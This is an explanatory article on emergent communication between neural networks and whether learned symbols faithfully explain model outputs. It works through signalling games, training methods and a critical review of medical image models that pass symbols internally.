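# Do the symbols that neural models learn to send explain their outputs?

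## What a learned message is, and what it must do to explain an output

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn to exchange symbols because doing so helps them with a task. Nobody assigns meanings to the symbols beforehand. One network, the sender, turns an input into a message, which is a single symbol or a short sequence of them. Another network, the receiver, acts on the message. The symbols and the way the trained networks use them make up an emergent language. The sender and receiver can be separate agents in a simulation or two halves of one model, such as a medical classifier whose first half passes symbols to a second half that outputs a diagnosis.

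That second arrangement suggests a way to explain what neural networks do. The activations inside a network are long lists of numbers that nobody can read. A message is short and lies on the path from input to output, so if someone could work out what its symbols mean, it might also explain the output. Most of these systems descend from a game that a philosopher published in 1969, and that game already shows both the promise of this approach and the trouble with it.

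### The signalling game

David Lewis introduced the game in *Convention*, a book about how signs can have conventional meanings. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) describe its parts in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sender perceives the state of the world but can only make signs, while the receiver can act but perceives only those signs. Both get a payoff that depends on whether the act suits the state. Lewis's example was the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are invading by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defences to match. The sexton's rule maps states to signs, Revere's maps signs to acts, and the payoff depends only on which act the two rules together produce in each state.

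One lantern for sea and two for land would have worked equally well, provided both men switched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) says most conventionalist theories share this thesis that there are alternatives that are in some sense equally good, and that nothing in the nature of things determines the choice between them.

Some stable pairs of rules convey no information. If the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees, Revere's best response is an all-purpose defence. Neither man can then do better by changing only his own rule, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A sender can also use one sign for several states while still distinguishing others, which Planer and Godfrey-Smith call partial pooling.

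Lewis assumed rational players with beliefs about one another. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection could produce the same codes without any of that, and trial-and-error learning can do it too. So the game can run on neural networks. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe the usual version:

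1. The sender receives an object, encoded as a vector of numbers.
2. It emits a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The receiver gets the symbols along with a handful of candidate objects, one of which matches the sender's, and picks one.
4. Both networks get a reward if the pick is right, and training adjusts the weights of both.

In the first rounds the symbols have no meaning, and the receiver can only guess. Any meaning they acquire comes from the adjustments in step 4. The game can be large. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the receiver had to use a message of up to 14 symbols, from a vocabulary of 10,000, to find one photograph among 128.

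### Training through a discrete message

Step 4 is technically difficult because the symbols are discrete. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss (a number that measures the error), then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The sender computes a probability for each symbol in the vocabulary and draws one at random. A tiny change in its weights shifts the probabilities slightly, but the drawn symbol either stays the same or jumps to a different one. Because the symbol doesn't change smoothly with the weights, backpropagation can't calculate through it how to adjust the sender.

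One way round this is to replace the symbol, during training, with a smooth approximation of it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for drawing a symbol at random. If the sender gives symbol $i$ the probability $p_i$, add to each $\log p_i$ a separate random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and take the symbol with the largest total. This picks each symbol with exactly its intended probability. "Take the largest" is the step without a slope, so they soften it:

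$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the result is a list of $K$ weights that add up to 1. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the list closer to a single symbol but makes the gradients noisier. For example, suppose three symbols have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At $\tau = 1$ the weights are about 0.44, 0.51 and 0.04, which is mostly a mix of the first two symbols. At $\tau = 0.1$ they are about 0.19, 0.81 and 0.00, so most of the weight is on the second symbol.

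The blur matters to anyone trying to read the messages, because real-valued weights can carry far more information than a symbol. Havrylov and Titov found that communication success dropped by up to 20% when they trained on blurred messages and then switched to true symbols. They therefore used the "straight-through" version, also from Jang and colleagues, in which the receiver always gets a true symbol and only the backward calculation uses the smooth weights. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but it usually points in a helpful direction.

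The other way round the difficulty is to treat the message as an action and reward it. The standard algorithm, REINFORCE, samples a message $m$ for an input $x$, records the loss $L$, and estimates the sender's gradient as the average of

$$(L - b)\,\nabla \log P(m \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a running average of past losses. A message that led to a lower loss than usual becomes more probable, and one that led to a higher loss becomes less so. No slope has to pass through the symbol. The price is noise: with 10,000 symbols and 14 positions there are up to $10^{56}$ possible messages, and training samples very few of them. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method, although it did better when messages were one symbol long. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *EGG*, a software toolkit for these games,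 also offer a hybrid, in which ordinary backpropagation trains the receiver and REINFORCE trains the sender.

In both methods, the loss scores the receiver's output. No term rewards the sender for using a symbol in a way that matches a human concept, so any such match arises because it happened to help.

### The case for messages as explanations

Boldt and Mortensen set three requirements for a model that explains itself. The explanation should be causally tied to the decision rather than a rationalisation after the fact, it should be in natural language, and producing it should not reduce the model's performance much.

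They then point out that the established methods each have a shortcoming. A language generator trained to describe a classifier's hidden states gives fluent text and lets the classifier be a strong model, but deleting the text would not change the decision. A model built from steps that people can follow, such as a decision tree, does use those steps to reach its decision, but it may be too simple for the job. A model that decides by way of messages seems to avoid both problems, because the networks on either side can be as deep as needed and the output still depends on the message between them. Boldt and Mortensen imagine a panel of networks that argue over an answer in their emergent language before they settle on it, so that the transcript is part of what produced the answer.

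That was a proposal, and in the literature up to 2024 the review found only one series of papers that had tried to use emergent communication for explanation. The papers all came from one group of researchers and dealt with medical image classifiers, and the review rated them a proof of concept. Learned symbols are discrete, like words, which might make them easier to interpret than continuous vectors, but the review lists this among the intuitions that still need evidence.

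Perrett (2024), in *Emergent Explainability*, argues most bluntly that the message and the output are causally related, because the task "can only be solved with the message". His experiment used all 256 truth tables for three binary inputs (a truth table lists the right output for every combination of inputs). One network received an arbitrary code for a table and sent a message. A second received the message and three input bits, and had to produce the table's entry for those bits. When agents never worked from one another's messages, accuracy on tables new to them stayed at chance. With more sharing, it rose towards 100%. This is decent evidence that the messages carried what the second network needed, but not that a person could read them. The messages were 32 real-valued activations, and Perrett describes the human-readable version as theoretical.

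### Readable, plausible, faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers conflate several qualities of an explanation, even though it can have one without the others. An explanation is readable if a person can understand it, plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of why. If that account is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no account.

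Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes another property, correctness, which is whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can argue well for the answer even when the model reached it another way. Readers can easily miss this because they usually check whether the explanation makes sense for the case in hand.

Three of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply to learned messages. First, a claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other explanation, and this includes models with messages built into them. Second, people's ratings of an explanation measure plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Third, an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. To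 show this, they invent a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon perform better because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model decided.

They also argue against requiring explanations to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather grade how faithful an explanation is, by task or by region of the input space.

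### Two links

A message connects the input to the output through the same two rules that the sexton and Revere followed. The first rule determines which features of the input cause the sender to emit the symbol, and the second determines what the symbol does to the output. Anyone who offers a message as an explanation is claiming that a particular feature was present and produced the symbol, and that the symbol produced the answer.

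The usual reason for trusting the message is a bottleneck, a design in which the receiver gets information about the input only through the message. Write the message as $m = S(x)$ and the output as $y = R(m)$, so that $y = R(S(x))$. If two inputs lead to different outputs, their messages must have differed. This guarantee covers only the second link, from message to output, and applies only when the outputs differ. A receiver can give the same output whatever message arrives, and a small area of research studies how to measure whether receivers use their messages.

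The bottleneck guarantees nothing about the first link. Suppose two features of the input, $f$ and $g$, always occur together in the training data. A sender that responds to $f$ and one that responds to $g$ then send the same messages through an equally tight bottleneck, and get the same rewards and loss.

The receiver is easier to inspect than the sender because a researcher can feed it messages by hand. Kharitonov and colleagues did this with a pair of networks that had learned to communicate images of handwritten digits using two symbols, each from a vocabulary of ten. They gave the receiver all 100 possible messages and looked at the pictures it drew. The first symbol tended to determine which digit appeared. The second sometimes had no effect and sometimes changed the digit's style. For example, when the first symbol was 7, the receiver drew a "1" and the second symbol set its slant.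 This test shows what each message makes the receiver draw, but not which strokes in the original image caused the sender to choose that message.

Using real words as symbols does not ensure that a message explains the output. Havrylov and Titov encouraged their models to send English-like messages by rewarding sequences that were probable under a language model, but they warn that the words may not keep their usual meanings, so "red" may not refer to red. Camburu describes a hypothetical model that scores film reviews, in which one part selects words from the review and another receives only those words. For "very good", the first part passes on only "very", and the second returns the top score. For "not good", the first part passes on only "not", and the second returns a strongly negative score. The word "good" is crucial to both scores but appears in neither message. Here "very" is worse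 than a symbol with no ordinary meaning, because its ordinary meaning misleads a reader about what it stands for in the model.

### A worked case: symbol 7

An invented hospital makes the two links easy to see. It has 100 patients, 40 of them on ward B. A sender receives each patient's record and passes one symbol to a receiver, which outputs a diagnosis and has no other access to the record. Training has settled on this arrangement:

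| Patients | With fever | Without fever | Symbol sent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward B (40) | 36 | 4 | 7 | flu |
| Other wards (60) | 6 | 54 | 3 | not flu |

The sender responds only to the ward. A researcher who does not know this collects the 40 records that produced symbol 7, notices that 36 of them show a fever, and writes down "7 means fever". This is a gloss, an ordinary meaning assigned to a learned symbol. It fits 90% of the symbol's uses, while only 42% of all patients have a fever, so the symbol does carry information about fever. Doctors would readily find the gloss plausible, because fever is a good reason to suspect flu. It is also readable and, in Camburu's sense, correct.

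We can also intervene, which means changing one thing and watching what else changes. If we set the temperature to normal in the records of the 36 feverish patients on ward B, the sender still emits 7 for all of them. If we instead keep the fever in one patient's record and change the ward, the symbol becomes 3. If we leave the records alone and replace 7 with 3 on its way to the receiver, the diagnosis changes from "flu" to "not flu". The output therefore depends on the message, but the gloss is still false.

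The gloss's 90% fit measures how far fever and ward B overlap in this hospital, so it does not make the gloss 90% faithful, even in Jacovi and Goldberg's graded sense. If the gloss were right, removing the fever would change the symbol in 36 cases, but it changes the symbol in none of them. In a hospital that spread its feverish patients evenly over the wards, the gloss would fit no better than chance. The diagnoses would also go wrong, and a clinician who had believed the symbol meant "fever" would have no warning.

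Glossing symbol 7 as "flu" doesn't explain the output either. The gloss is accurate about the receiver, but it makes the message a label code, one that supplies the answer without a reason. The explanation is then circular, since it says only that the output is "flu" because the message means "flu".

The researcher did have a clue in the ten patients who break the pattern, four on ward B without a fever and six elsewhere with one. If fever and ward had matched perfectly, only an intervention could have told the two glosses apart. Intervening is easy in a record with separate fields for temperature and ward, but harder in an image, where removing a feature means painting over pixels. Camburu notes that blanking out or deleting features can leave inputs unlike anything in the training data. If a symbol changes on such an input, it may have changed because of the damage rather than the missing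 feature.

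## Chest X-ray and brain-tumour models that pass symbols internally

In 2020 a group at GE Research began building learned messages into medical image models. Theirs are the papers that Boldt and Mortensen found when they looked for emergent communication used as explanation. Chowdhury, Kubricht and colleagues (2020), in *ESCELL*, used the method to classify cells in pathology, and papers on chest X-rays, brain tumours and COVID-19 scans appeared the same year. Chowdhury, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent symbolic language based deep medical image classification*, give as their motive that doctors and policymakers refuse to adopt models that don't show the logic behind their decisions. They hoped that symbols would let people read that logic, and perhaps derive explicit rules from it, as in older AI systems that worked entirely with symbols.

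### One symbol between the X-ray and the answer

Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. To detect it, Chowdhury and colleagues used part of CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They trained on 97,265 images, used 24,318 for validation and kept 234 for the final test. Their model works in three steps:

1. The sender, a standard image network called ResNet50, turns the X-ray into 2,048 numbers.
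2. A symbol generator uses the Gumbel-softmax method to turn those numbers into one symbol from a vocabulary of 100.
3. The receiver, a small network, takes the symbol and outputs probabilities for "effusion" and "no effusion".

The baseline was the same model trained without step 2, so all 2,048 numbers went straight to the receiver. The authors also built a smaller model for cells. It takes 28 measurements of brightness and shape, seven for each of four proteins that mark cell types, and has to name the right marker.

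| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Symbols used |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray baseline | 73.07% | 0.677 | none |
| X-ray with one symbol | 77.35% | 0.697 | 20, 66, 73, 85, 88 |
| Cell baseline | 98.20% | 0.982 | none |
| Cell with one symbol | 97.07% | 0.971 | 4, 20, 47, 58 |

The authors suggest that the symbol generator improved the X-ray model by acting as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from learning the quirks of its training images. That could be true, but the evidence is thin. The scores correspond to 181 correct answers out of 234 for the symbol model and 171 for the baseline. If the models disagreed on 40 images, for example, the symbol model must have been right on 25 of them and the baseline on 15. A fair coin tossed 40 times splits at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

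F1 is $2TP/(2TP + E)$, where $TP$ is the number of detected effusions and $E$ is the total number of errors, here 63 for the baseline and 53 for the symbol model. If the F1 scores refer to the "effusion" class, as is usual for a yes-or-no task, the only whole numbers of detected effusions that fit them are 66 for the baseline and 61 for the symbol model. The symbol model therefore missed five more real effusions and gave fifteen fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold for outputting "effusion" can produce the same kind of change in any classifier, so the ten extra correct answers needn't mean that the symbol model reads X-rays better.

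Still, compressing 2,048 numbers into one symbol did no obvious harm. A yes-or-no answer needs only two symbols, so a sender that has already computed the answer loses nothing by sending it as one symbol. The cell model seems to do this. It has four symbols for four markers and classifies 166 of 171 test samples correctly, about two fewer than its baseline. The receiver then only has to translate each symbol into the name of a marker, so the message is a code for the label.

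### Five symbols, two answers

The X-ray model offers more to interpret, since it uses five symbols for two answers. Symbols 20, 85 and 88 lead to "effusion", and 66 and 73 lead to "no effusion". Chowdhury and colleagues looked at test images for each symbol and suggested what it might mean:

- **20 and 85:** different amounts of fluid.
- **73:** no effusion, but something obscures part of the image (the authors call this occlusion).
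- **66:** no effusion and nothing in the way.
- **88:** the model's uncertainty, or an error in the annotation, because the images had no effusion according to their labels.

They propose sending cases with symbol 88 to a medical expert.

Even if all of these glosses are true, they don't explain the diagnoses. The receiver outputs "effusion" for both 20 and 85, so replacing one with the other before it reached the receiver would not change the diagnosis. If the amount of fluid separates the two symbols, that difference can't be why the model output "effusion" in either case. The same holds if an obscured view separates 66 from 73. The answer changes only between the group 20, 85 and 88 and the group 66 and 73, so the five symbols explain no more of the answer than two labels would. The glosses describe what varies within each group.

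One likely reason that training produces five symbols when two are enough is that the receiver outputs a probability, and the loss depends on how good that probability is. Suppose 100 X-rays all look more like effusion than not. In 50 clear images, 90% of the patients have an effusion, while in 50 murky ones only 60% do. If the sender uses one symbol for all 100, the receiver's best output is a probability of 0.75, and the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer) is about 0.56. If the sender uses a separate symbol for the murky images, the receiver can output 0.9 for the clear images and 0.6 for the murky ones, which lowers the loss to about 0.50 even though the diagnosis is still "effusion" for all 100 X-rays.

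So the difference between 20 and 85 may well affect the model's confidence. The amount of fluid could produce that difference, but so could anything else that makes an X-ray easier or harder to classify, such as the patient's position or the quality of the image. Printing the receiver's probability for each of the five symbols would have been an easy way to check the effect on confidence, but the paper reports only the diagnosis that each symbol leads to.

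The probability for symbol 88 would be especially useful, because it should be near 0.5 if 88 stands for uncertainty. The other suggestion, that 88 marks wrong annotations, is harder to accept, because the sender receives only the image and must be responding to something in it. The receiver learned to answer "effusion" to 88, presumably because most of the training images with that symbol had that label. The test images that the authors noticed may just be ones the model got wrong.

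Testing the gloss about fluid would mean adding fluid to the image, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether 85 changes to 20. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, a review of interpretability methods, describe image generators that could help. Researchers have used them to alter chest X-rays step by step until a classifier's output changes. According to the review, such images have limited resolution and may contain unrealistic changes. A switch from 85 to 20 would therefore need further checking, but it would still be better evidence than a row of sample images.

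### One symbol or a blend

All of this assumes that the receiver gets one symbol and nothing else, but Chowdhury and colleagues contradict themselves on this point. They write in the methods section that only discrete representations pass from sender to receiver, then write in the conclusion that the generator produces "a continuous relaxation", which is the list of 100 weights that Gumbel-softmax puts in place of a symbol.

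How the symbols can be read depends on whether the receiver gets a single symbol or a full probability distribution after training. *Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (2022), which describes a similar one-symbol model, specifies that at evaluation the layer picks the largest entry and emits a single symbol. The GE group built its models in PyTorch, a software library whose Gumbel-softmax function returns a single symbol if its "hard" setting is on and a full probability distribution if it is off. The instructions in the group's repository, *Code for emergent symbolic classification*, list the commands for training and testing but not which setting they use.

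The difference could be large. A choice among 100 symbols carries at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, and a choice among the five in use at most 2.3, whereas a list of 100 weights that add up to 1 has 99 numbers free to vary. For example, two X-rays could both have a weight of 0.6 on symbol 85, with the remaining 0.4 on symbol 20 for one and on symbol 66 for the other. A researcher who records only the symbol with the largest weight would write down "85" for both, but the receiver would get two different messages and might output different diagnoses.

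The output probabilities would also settle whether the receiver gets only the symbol. If it does, all X-rays with the same symbol must get exactly the same probability, so the 234 test images can produce at most five different values.

### Tracing a symbol back to the input

Sample images can only suggest what made the sender choose a symbol. For the cell model, Chowdhury and colleagues used a more direct method called neuron conductance. It measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one unit of the network, which here is the unit for a symbol. For input feature $i$, the amount is

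$$C_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ is a neutral baseline, $y$ is the activation of the symbol's unit and $F$ is the output. The method starts at the baseline and moves in a straight line to the actual input, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At each point it multiplies the feature's effect on the symbol by the symbol's effect on the output, and it adds these products up along the way. The conductance of the whole unit is the sum over all features.

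For example, take $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $F = y^2/10$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, $y$ is $3\alpha$ and the derivative of $F$ with respect to $y$ is $0.6\alpha$. Because $x_1$ has a coefficient of 2 in $y$, it contributes $\int_0^1 2(0.6\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.6$, while $x_2$ contributes $\int_0^1 0.6\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.3$. These add up to 0.9, which is the full rise in the output from the baseline to the input.

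The authors averaged these values over the 171 test samples. They conclude that each marker's symbol picks up information from that marker's measurements. This is better evidence about the link from input to symbol than a correlation would be. In the invented hospital of the previous section, conductance would attribute symbol 7 entirely to the ward rather than to the fever.

Conductance shows which measurements count, but not the rule that the sender applies to them. Averaging can hide that a feature pushes towards the symbol in some samples and away from it in others. The values also depend on a baseline that the paper doesn't specify. Because a discrete symbol has no gradient, the calculation has to use the smooth weights that stand in for it. Replacing the seven measurements of one marker with those from another cell, and checking whether the symbol changes, would have avoided most of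 these problems. This would have been easy because the input is a list of 28 separate numbers, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't apply conductance to the X-ray model, so the interpretations about fluid and occlusion rest on looking at pictures.

### A tumour model with two ways round its message

Santamaria-Pang, Kubricht and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Emergent Language Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Model Interpretability*, tried a harder task. Segmentation means deciding for every pixel of an image whether it belongs to, say, a tumour, and the result is called a mask. They used brain scans from 110 patients and started from U-Net, a standard segmentation network. Their version, SUNet (for Symbolic UNet), produces a mask as follows:

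1. The U-Net processes one slice of the scan and outputs a map, $x$. This is almost the finished mask. Only the last function, which turns each value into a number between 0 and 1, is missing.
2. The sender receives $x$ and emits a sentence, for example ten symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. It is an LSTM, a network that handles sequences one item at a time and keeps a running memory, its hidden state.
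3. The receiver, another LSTM, produces a second map, $x'$.
4. A final layer combines $x$ and $x'$ into the mask.

In step 4, the final layer receives the U-Net's map $x$ directly, so it could ignore $x'$ and still produce a good mask. The message can't add information about the scan, because the sender's only information about the scan is $x$. The sender and receiver might still help by computing something useful from $x$, such as a summary of the whole slice, since the final layer works on small neighbourhoods of pixels. But the loss measures only the quality of the mask, and nothing in the design makes the mask depend on the symbols.

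The message itself can also carry information that is missing from the ten symbols, because the receiver's input is the sender's last hidden state, a list of 1,024 real numbers, rather than the symbols. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues treat this list as an encoding of the sentence. But the sender's LSTM took in $x$ before it emitted any symbol, and its last hidden state can retain information about $x$ that the sentence lacks. Two scans could therefore have the same ten symbols and different hidden states. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 hold at most 133 bits, while 1,024 numbers at the usual 32 bits each take up 32,768 bits. Even if the researchers removed the direct route from the U-Net to the final layer, the mask would still depend on a long list of numbers that nobody can read, which is the problem that symbols were meant to solve.

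SUNet produced good masks in some settings. Masks are usually graded by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. The earlier study that SUNet builds on reached 81.4 out of 100. SUNet reached 89.1 with four symbols from a vocabulary of 100, and 90.0 with ten from 10,000. It reached only 81.5 with 20 symbols from 10,000, and in one other setting it scored 78.8, below the earlier study. These are each model's best scores on validation data, so they are somewhat flattering, because the same data was used to pick the best result and to grade it.

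The masks matched the tumours closely, but a U-Net with a useless receiver attached could also produce good masks. The match therefore doesn't show that the receiver interpreted the sender's sentences correctly, although the authors suggest that it does.

### What the regressions measured

The authors then examined whether the symbols carried clinical information. They took the symbol at one position in the sentence, fitted a regression that predicted some property of the tumour or the patient from it, and repeated this for the other positions. For each property they reported the position that predicted it best. They did this for five models. The scores for the model with ten symbols and 10,000 words, which had the best masks, were:

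| Property | Best position | Score | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 1st | 0.48 | 0.27–0.67 |
| Area of the tumour | 2nd | 0.43 | 0.27–0.44 |
| Side of the brain | 1st | 0.37 | 0.22–0.41 |
| Location in the brain | 1st | 0.23 | 0.11–0.23 |
| Genetic group (from microRNA) | 1st | 0.13 | 0.06–0.13 |
| Type of tumour tissue | 2nd | 0.12 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Eccentricity (how elongated the tumour is) | 2nd | 0.11 | 0.06–0.19 |
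| Grade of tumour tissue | 1st | 0.09 | 0.03–0.09 |

For area and eccentricity the score is a squared correlation. For the rest it is McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{model}}}{\log L_{\text{null}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that the fitted regression gives to the observed data, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the probability from a regression that ignores the symbols and uses only the overall frequencies. The score measures how much the symbols improve the predicted probabilities, not the share of correct answers. If half of the slices contain a tumour, the regression without symbols gives each true answer a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.48 means that using the symbol raises the geometric mean of these probabilities to about 0.70. The symbol therefore gives useful information about whether a slice contains a tumour, but it is far from meaning "tumour".

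The symbols were better at predicting a tumour's presence, area, side and location, which anyone can read off the mask, than its tissue grade, tissue type and genetic group, which nobody can. They predicted those last three poorly. Eccentricity is an exception, because it is a property of the mask but the symbols predicted it badly. The overall pattern fits the design, in which the sender receives a nearly finished mask and describes it. The symbols partly summarise where the U-Net has found a tumour and how big it is. They don't help explain why the U-Net marked those pixels, since it had done so before the sender produced its first symbol.

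Even the better scores are probably too high. Choosing the best of ten or twenty positions for each property favours positions that did well by luck. More seriously, the paper describes no test of the fitted regressions on slices left out of the fitting. That matters a lot with a large vocabulary. A symbol's number is only a name, so a regression should treat each symbol as a separate category. It then fits the tumour area perfectly for any slice whose symbol appears nowhere else. Even if symbols were assigned to slices at random, with $k$ different symbols over $n$ slices, the expected squared correlation in a linear regression would be $(k-1)/(n-1)$, or about 0.2 with 200 symbols and 1,000 slices. The paper doesn't report how many different symbols appeared at each position, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from this chance fit.

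Holding out random slices wouldn't be enough either, because all slices from one patient share the same tumour grade and genetic group. A symbol that responds to the shape of one patient's head would predict that patient's tumour grade in every slice. A fair test would fit the regression on some patients and check it on others.

The authors' interpretations of particular sentences also conflict. For one patient, they link sentences beginning "657, 653" to normal tissue, but they later list a sentence with the same beginning as a possible sign of a small tumour. The symbol 657 might mean something like "little or no tumour", but it might equally mean "a slice near the edge of the scan", because the tumour-free examples with this symbol come from the top and bottom of the brain. Tumours are presumably rarer there, so both meanings would fit most of the same images, as "ward" and "fever" did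 in the hospital.

One comparison between the models weakly suggests that the masks don't rely on the symbols. In the model with four symbols from a vocabulary of 100, the best position predicted the presence of a tumour with a score of only 0.27, yet the masks scored 89.1. In the model with 20 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, the best position scored 0.59 and the masks scored 81.5. If the masks relied on the symbols, one might expect more predictive symbols to go with better masks. However, a single position may not represent the whole sentence of symbols, and a few models are not enough to prove the point.

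### The test that is missing

A much better test would be to replace the message and see what happens to the mask. If slice A has a tumour and slice B has none, researchers could run the model on A, keep the U-Net's map of A, and give the receiver the message from B. They could then compare the new mask with the old one.

Because the receiver reads the hidden state, the replacement should be done in two ways. Replacing the whole hidden state shows whether the receiver affects the mask at all. Feeding B's symbols through the sender's LSTM while keeping whatever its memory holds from A is more informative, because it shows whether the symbols, the readable part of the message, matter.

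If the mask stays the same in both versions, the message doesn't affect it. If the tumour shrinks or disappears from the mask, the output depends on the message, and researchers can go on to ask what each symbol means. A mask that merely gets worse is harder to interpret, because the final layer was trained only on maps and messages from the same slice, and an unfamiliar combination may cause errors. As a control, researchers can use a message from another slice with a tumour of the same size in the same place. If the mask gets just as much worse, the change came from the mismatch and not from what the message conveyed.

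Salahuddin and colleagues review concept bottleneck models, which were already familiar in medical imaging. These models first predict concepts that experts have named, then base the answer on those predictions. In one that grades knee arthritis, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Clinicians can change a predicted concept and see how the grade changes, and their corrections improved the results. But the learned concepts may not mean what their names suggest. The review cites one study in which they carried information beyond the named concepts, and another in which they didn't relate meaningfully to the input image.

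The same review describes SUNet's receiver as generating the mask based on the symbolic sentence, and calls the sentences interpretable in terms of tumour characteristics. It does not mention the bypass or the hidden state. A clinician relying on the review would reasonably think the sentence determined the mask.

### The COVID-19 version

Chowdhury, Santamaria-Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Semantic Segmentation and Interpretation of COVID-19 Lung Infections in Chest*, attached the same sender and receiver to three segmentation networks and used them to mark infected areas in lung CT scans. The bypass and the hidden state are also the same. Dice scores, here out of 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for U-Net, from 0.73 to 0.75 for its successor UNet++, and from 0.75 to 0.77 for InfNet, a network designed for COVID-19 scans. The study used 26 scans for training and three for testing, so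 one unusual patient could change these averages a good deal.

The improvement shows at most that the added module helps, not that the symbols do, because the module also brings extra layers and a continuous hidden state. A fairer comparison would add a module of the same size without symbols. The authors instead varied the sentence length (8 or 16 symbols) and the vocabulary size (1,000 or 10,000). Each network's Dice score changed by at most 0.02, although sentences at the largest setting can carry more than two and a half times as many bits as those at the smallest. The authors take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the scores would also stay about the same if the masks didn't depend on the symbols.

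Vocabulary size did affect the regressions. The best scores for predicting the presence of infection (0.53) and its area (0.74) came from models with 10,000 symbols, whose masks were no better than those of models with 1,000. Larger vocabularies may allow finer descriptions, but they also make it easier for a regression to fit chance patterns, and the paper again describes no held-out test of the fits.

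The paper reports that the fifth symbol seems to go with the presence of infection, and it prints enough sentences to check this by hand. In nine slices from one scan, the fifth symbol is 108 in all four healthy slices and 155 in all five infected ones. In eleven slices from another scan, 108 appears in four of the five healthy slices but also in two of the six infected ones, and 155 appears in three infected slices and one healthy one. Reading 108 as healthy and 155 as infected is therefore correct for all nine slices from the first scan but only seven of the eleven from the second.

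Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that adding symbols doesn't automatically make a deep network interpretable, and they call their analyses preliminary. They propose mapping each symbol to regions of the image and translating the symbols into English.

### After 2020

Part of the team took up the first proposal, though not with medical images. In *Grounded Language Acquisition from Object and Action Imagery*, Kubricht, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a sender to describe sketches of 20 kinds of object, and drawings of 20 kinds of human movement, in ten symbols each. A separate classifier then had to name the category from the symbols alone, so this design has no bypass. The classifier got 33% of the sketches right when the training task was to pick out one particular image from a batch of 32, and 88% when the task was to match images of the same category. Kubricht, Yang and colleagues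 attribute the difference to the extra supervision. The symbols encoded the category well when training rewarded the sender for it, which brings them closer to being a label code.

Kubricht and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find out what individual symbols referred to. This method uses the network's gradients to calculate which regions of an image contributed to a result. For one sketch of a seagull, the message was symbol 4 followed by symbol 24 nine times. The highlighted region for 24 started at the legs, moved to the body and ended at the head. The researchers suggest that the message builds up the idea of a seagull piece by piece. But if the same symbol goes with legs, body and head in turn, it can't mean just one of them, and its position in the message must contribute part of the meaning. In a drawing of jumping jacks, symbol 1 seemed to stand for the torso and 13 for the feet and knees,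 but these meanings didn't carry over to other movements. The researchers report that the symbols had no consistent meaning across categories, and leave the problem to future work.

This appears to be the closest the team has come to a medical follow-up. Some of its members are also named on Santamaria-Pang, Zhao and colleagues' patent *Emergent Language Based Data Encryption*, which puts emergent language to a different use, encrypting data so that outsiders can't read it. Others have not filled the gap, and *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the interpretation of agents' messages as not extensively studied.

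Chest X-ray researchers have also tried to get readable units without a sender and receiver. *CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and Shah, 2025) starts from a diagnostic classifier and uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. It expresses each prediction as a sum of 20 to 50 patterns and gives each pattern a gallery of images that activate it. The sum can show how much each pattern added to the answer, which five interchangeable symbols could not. But the galleries are the same kind of evidence that the GE group had for its symbols, and a name based on a gallery needs the same test of changing the feature in the image and seeing whether the pattern responds.

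## Agents that send informative messages which nobody uses

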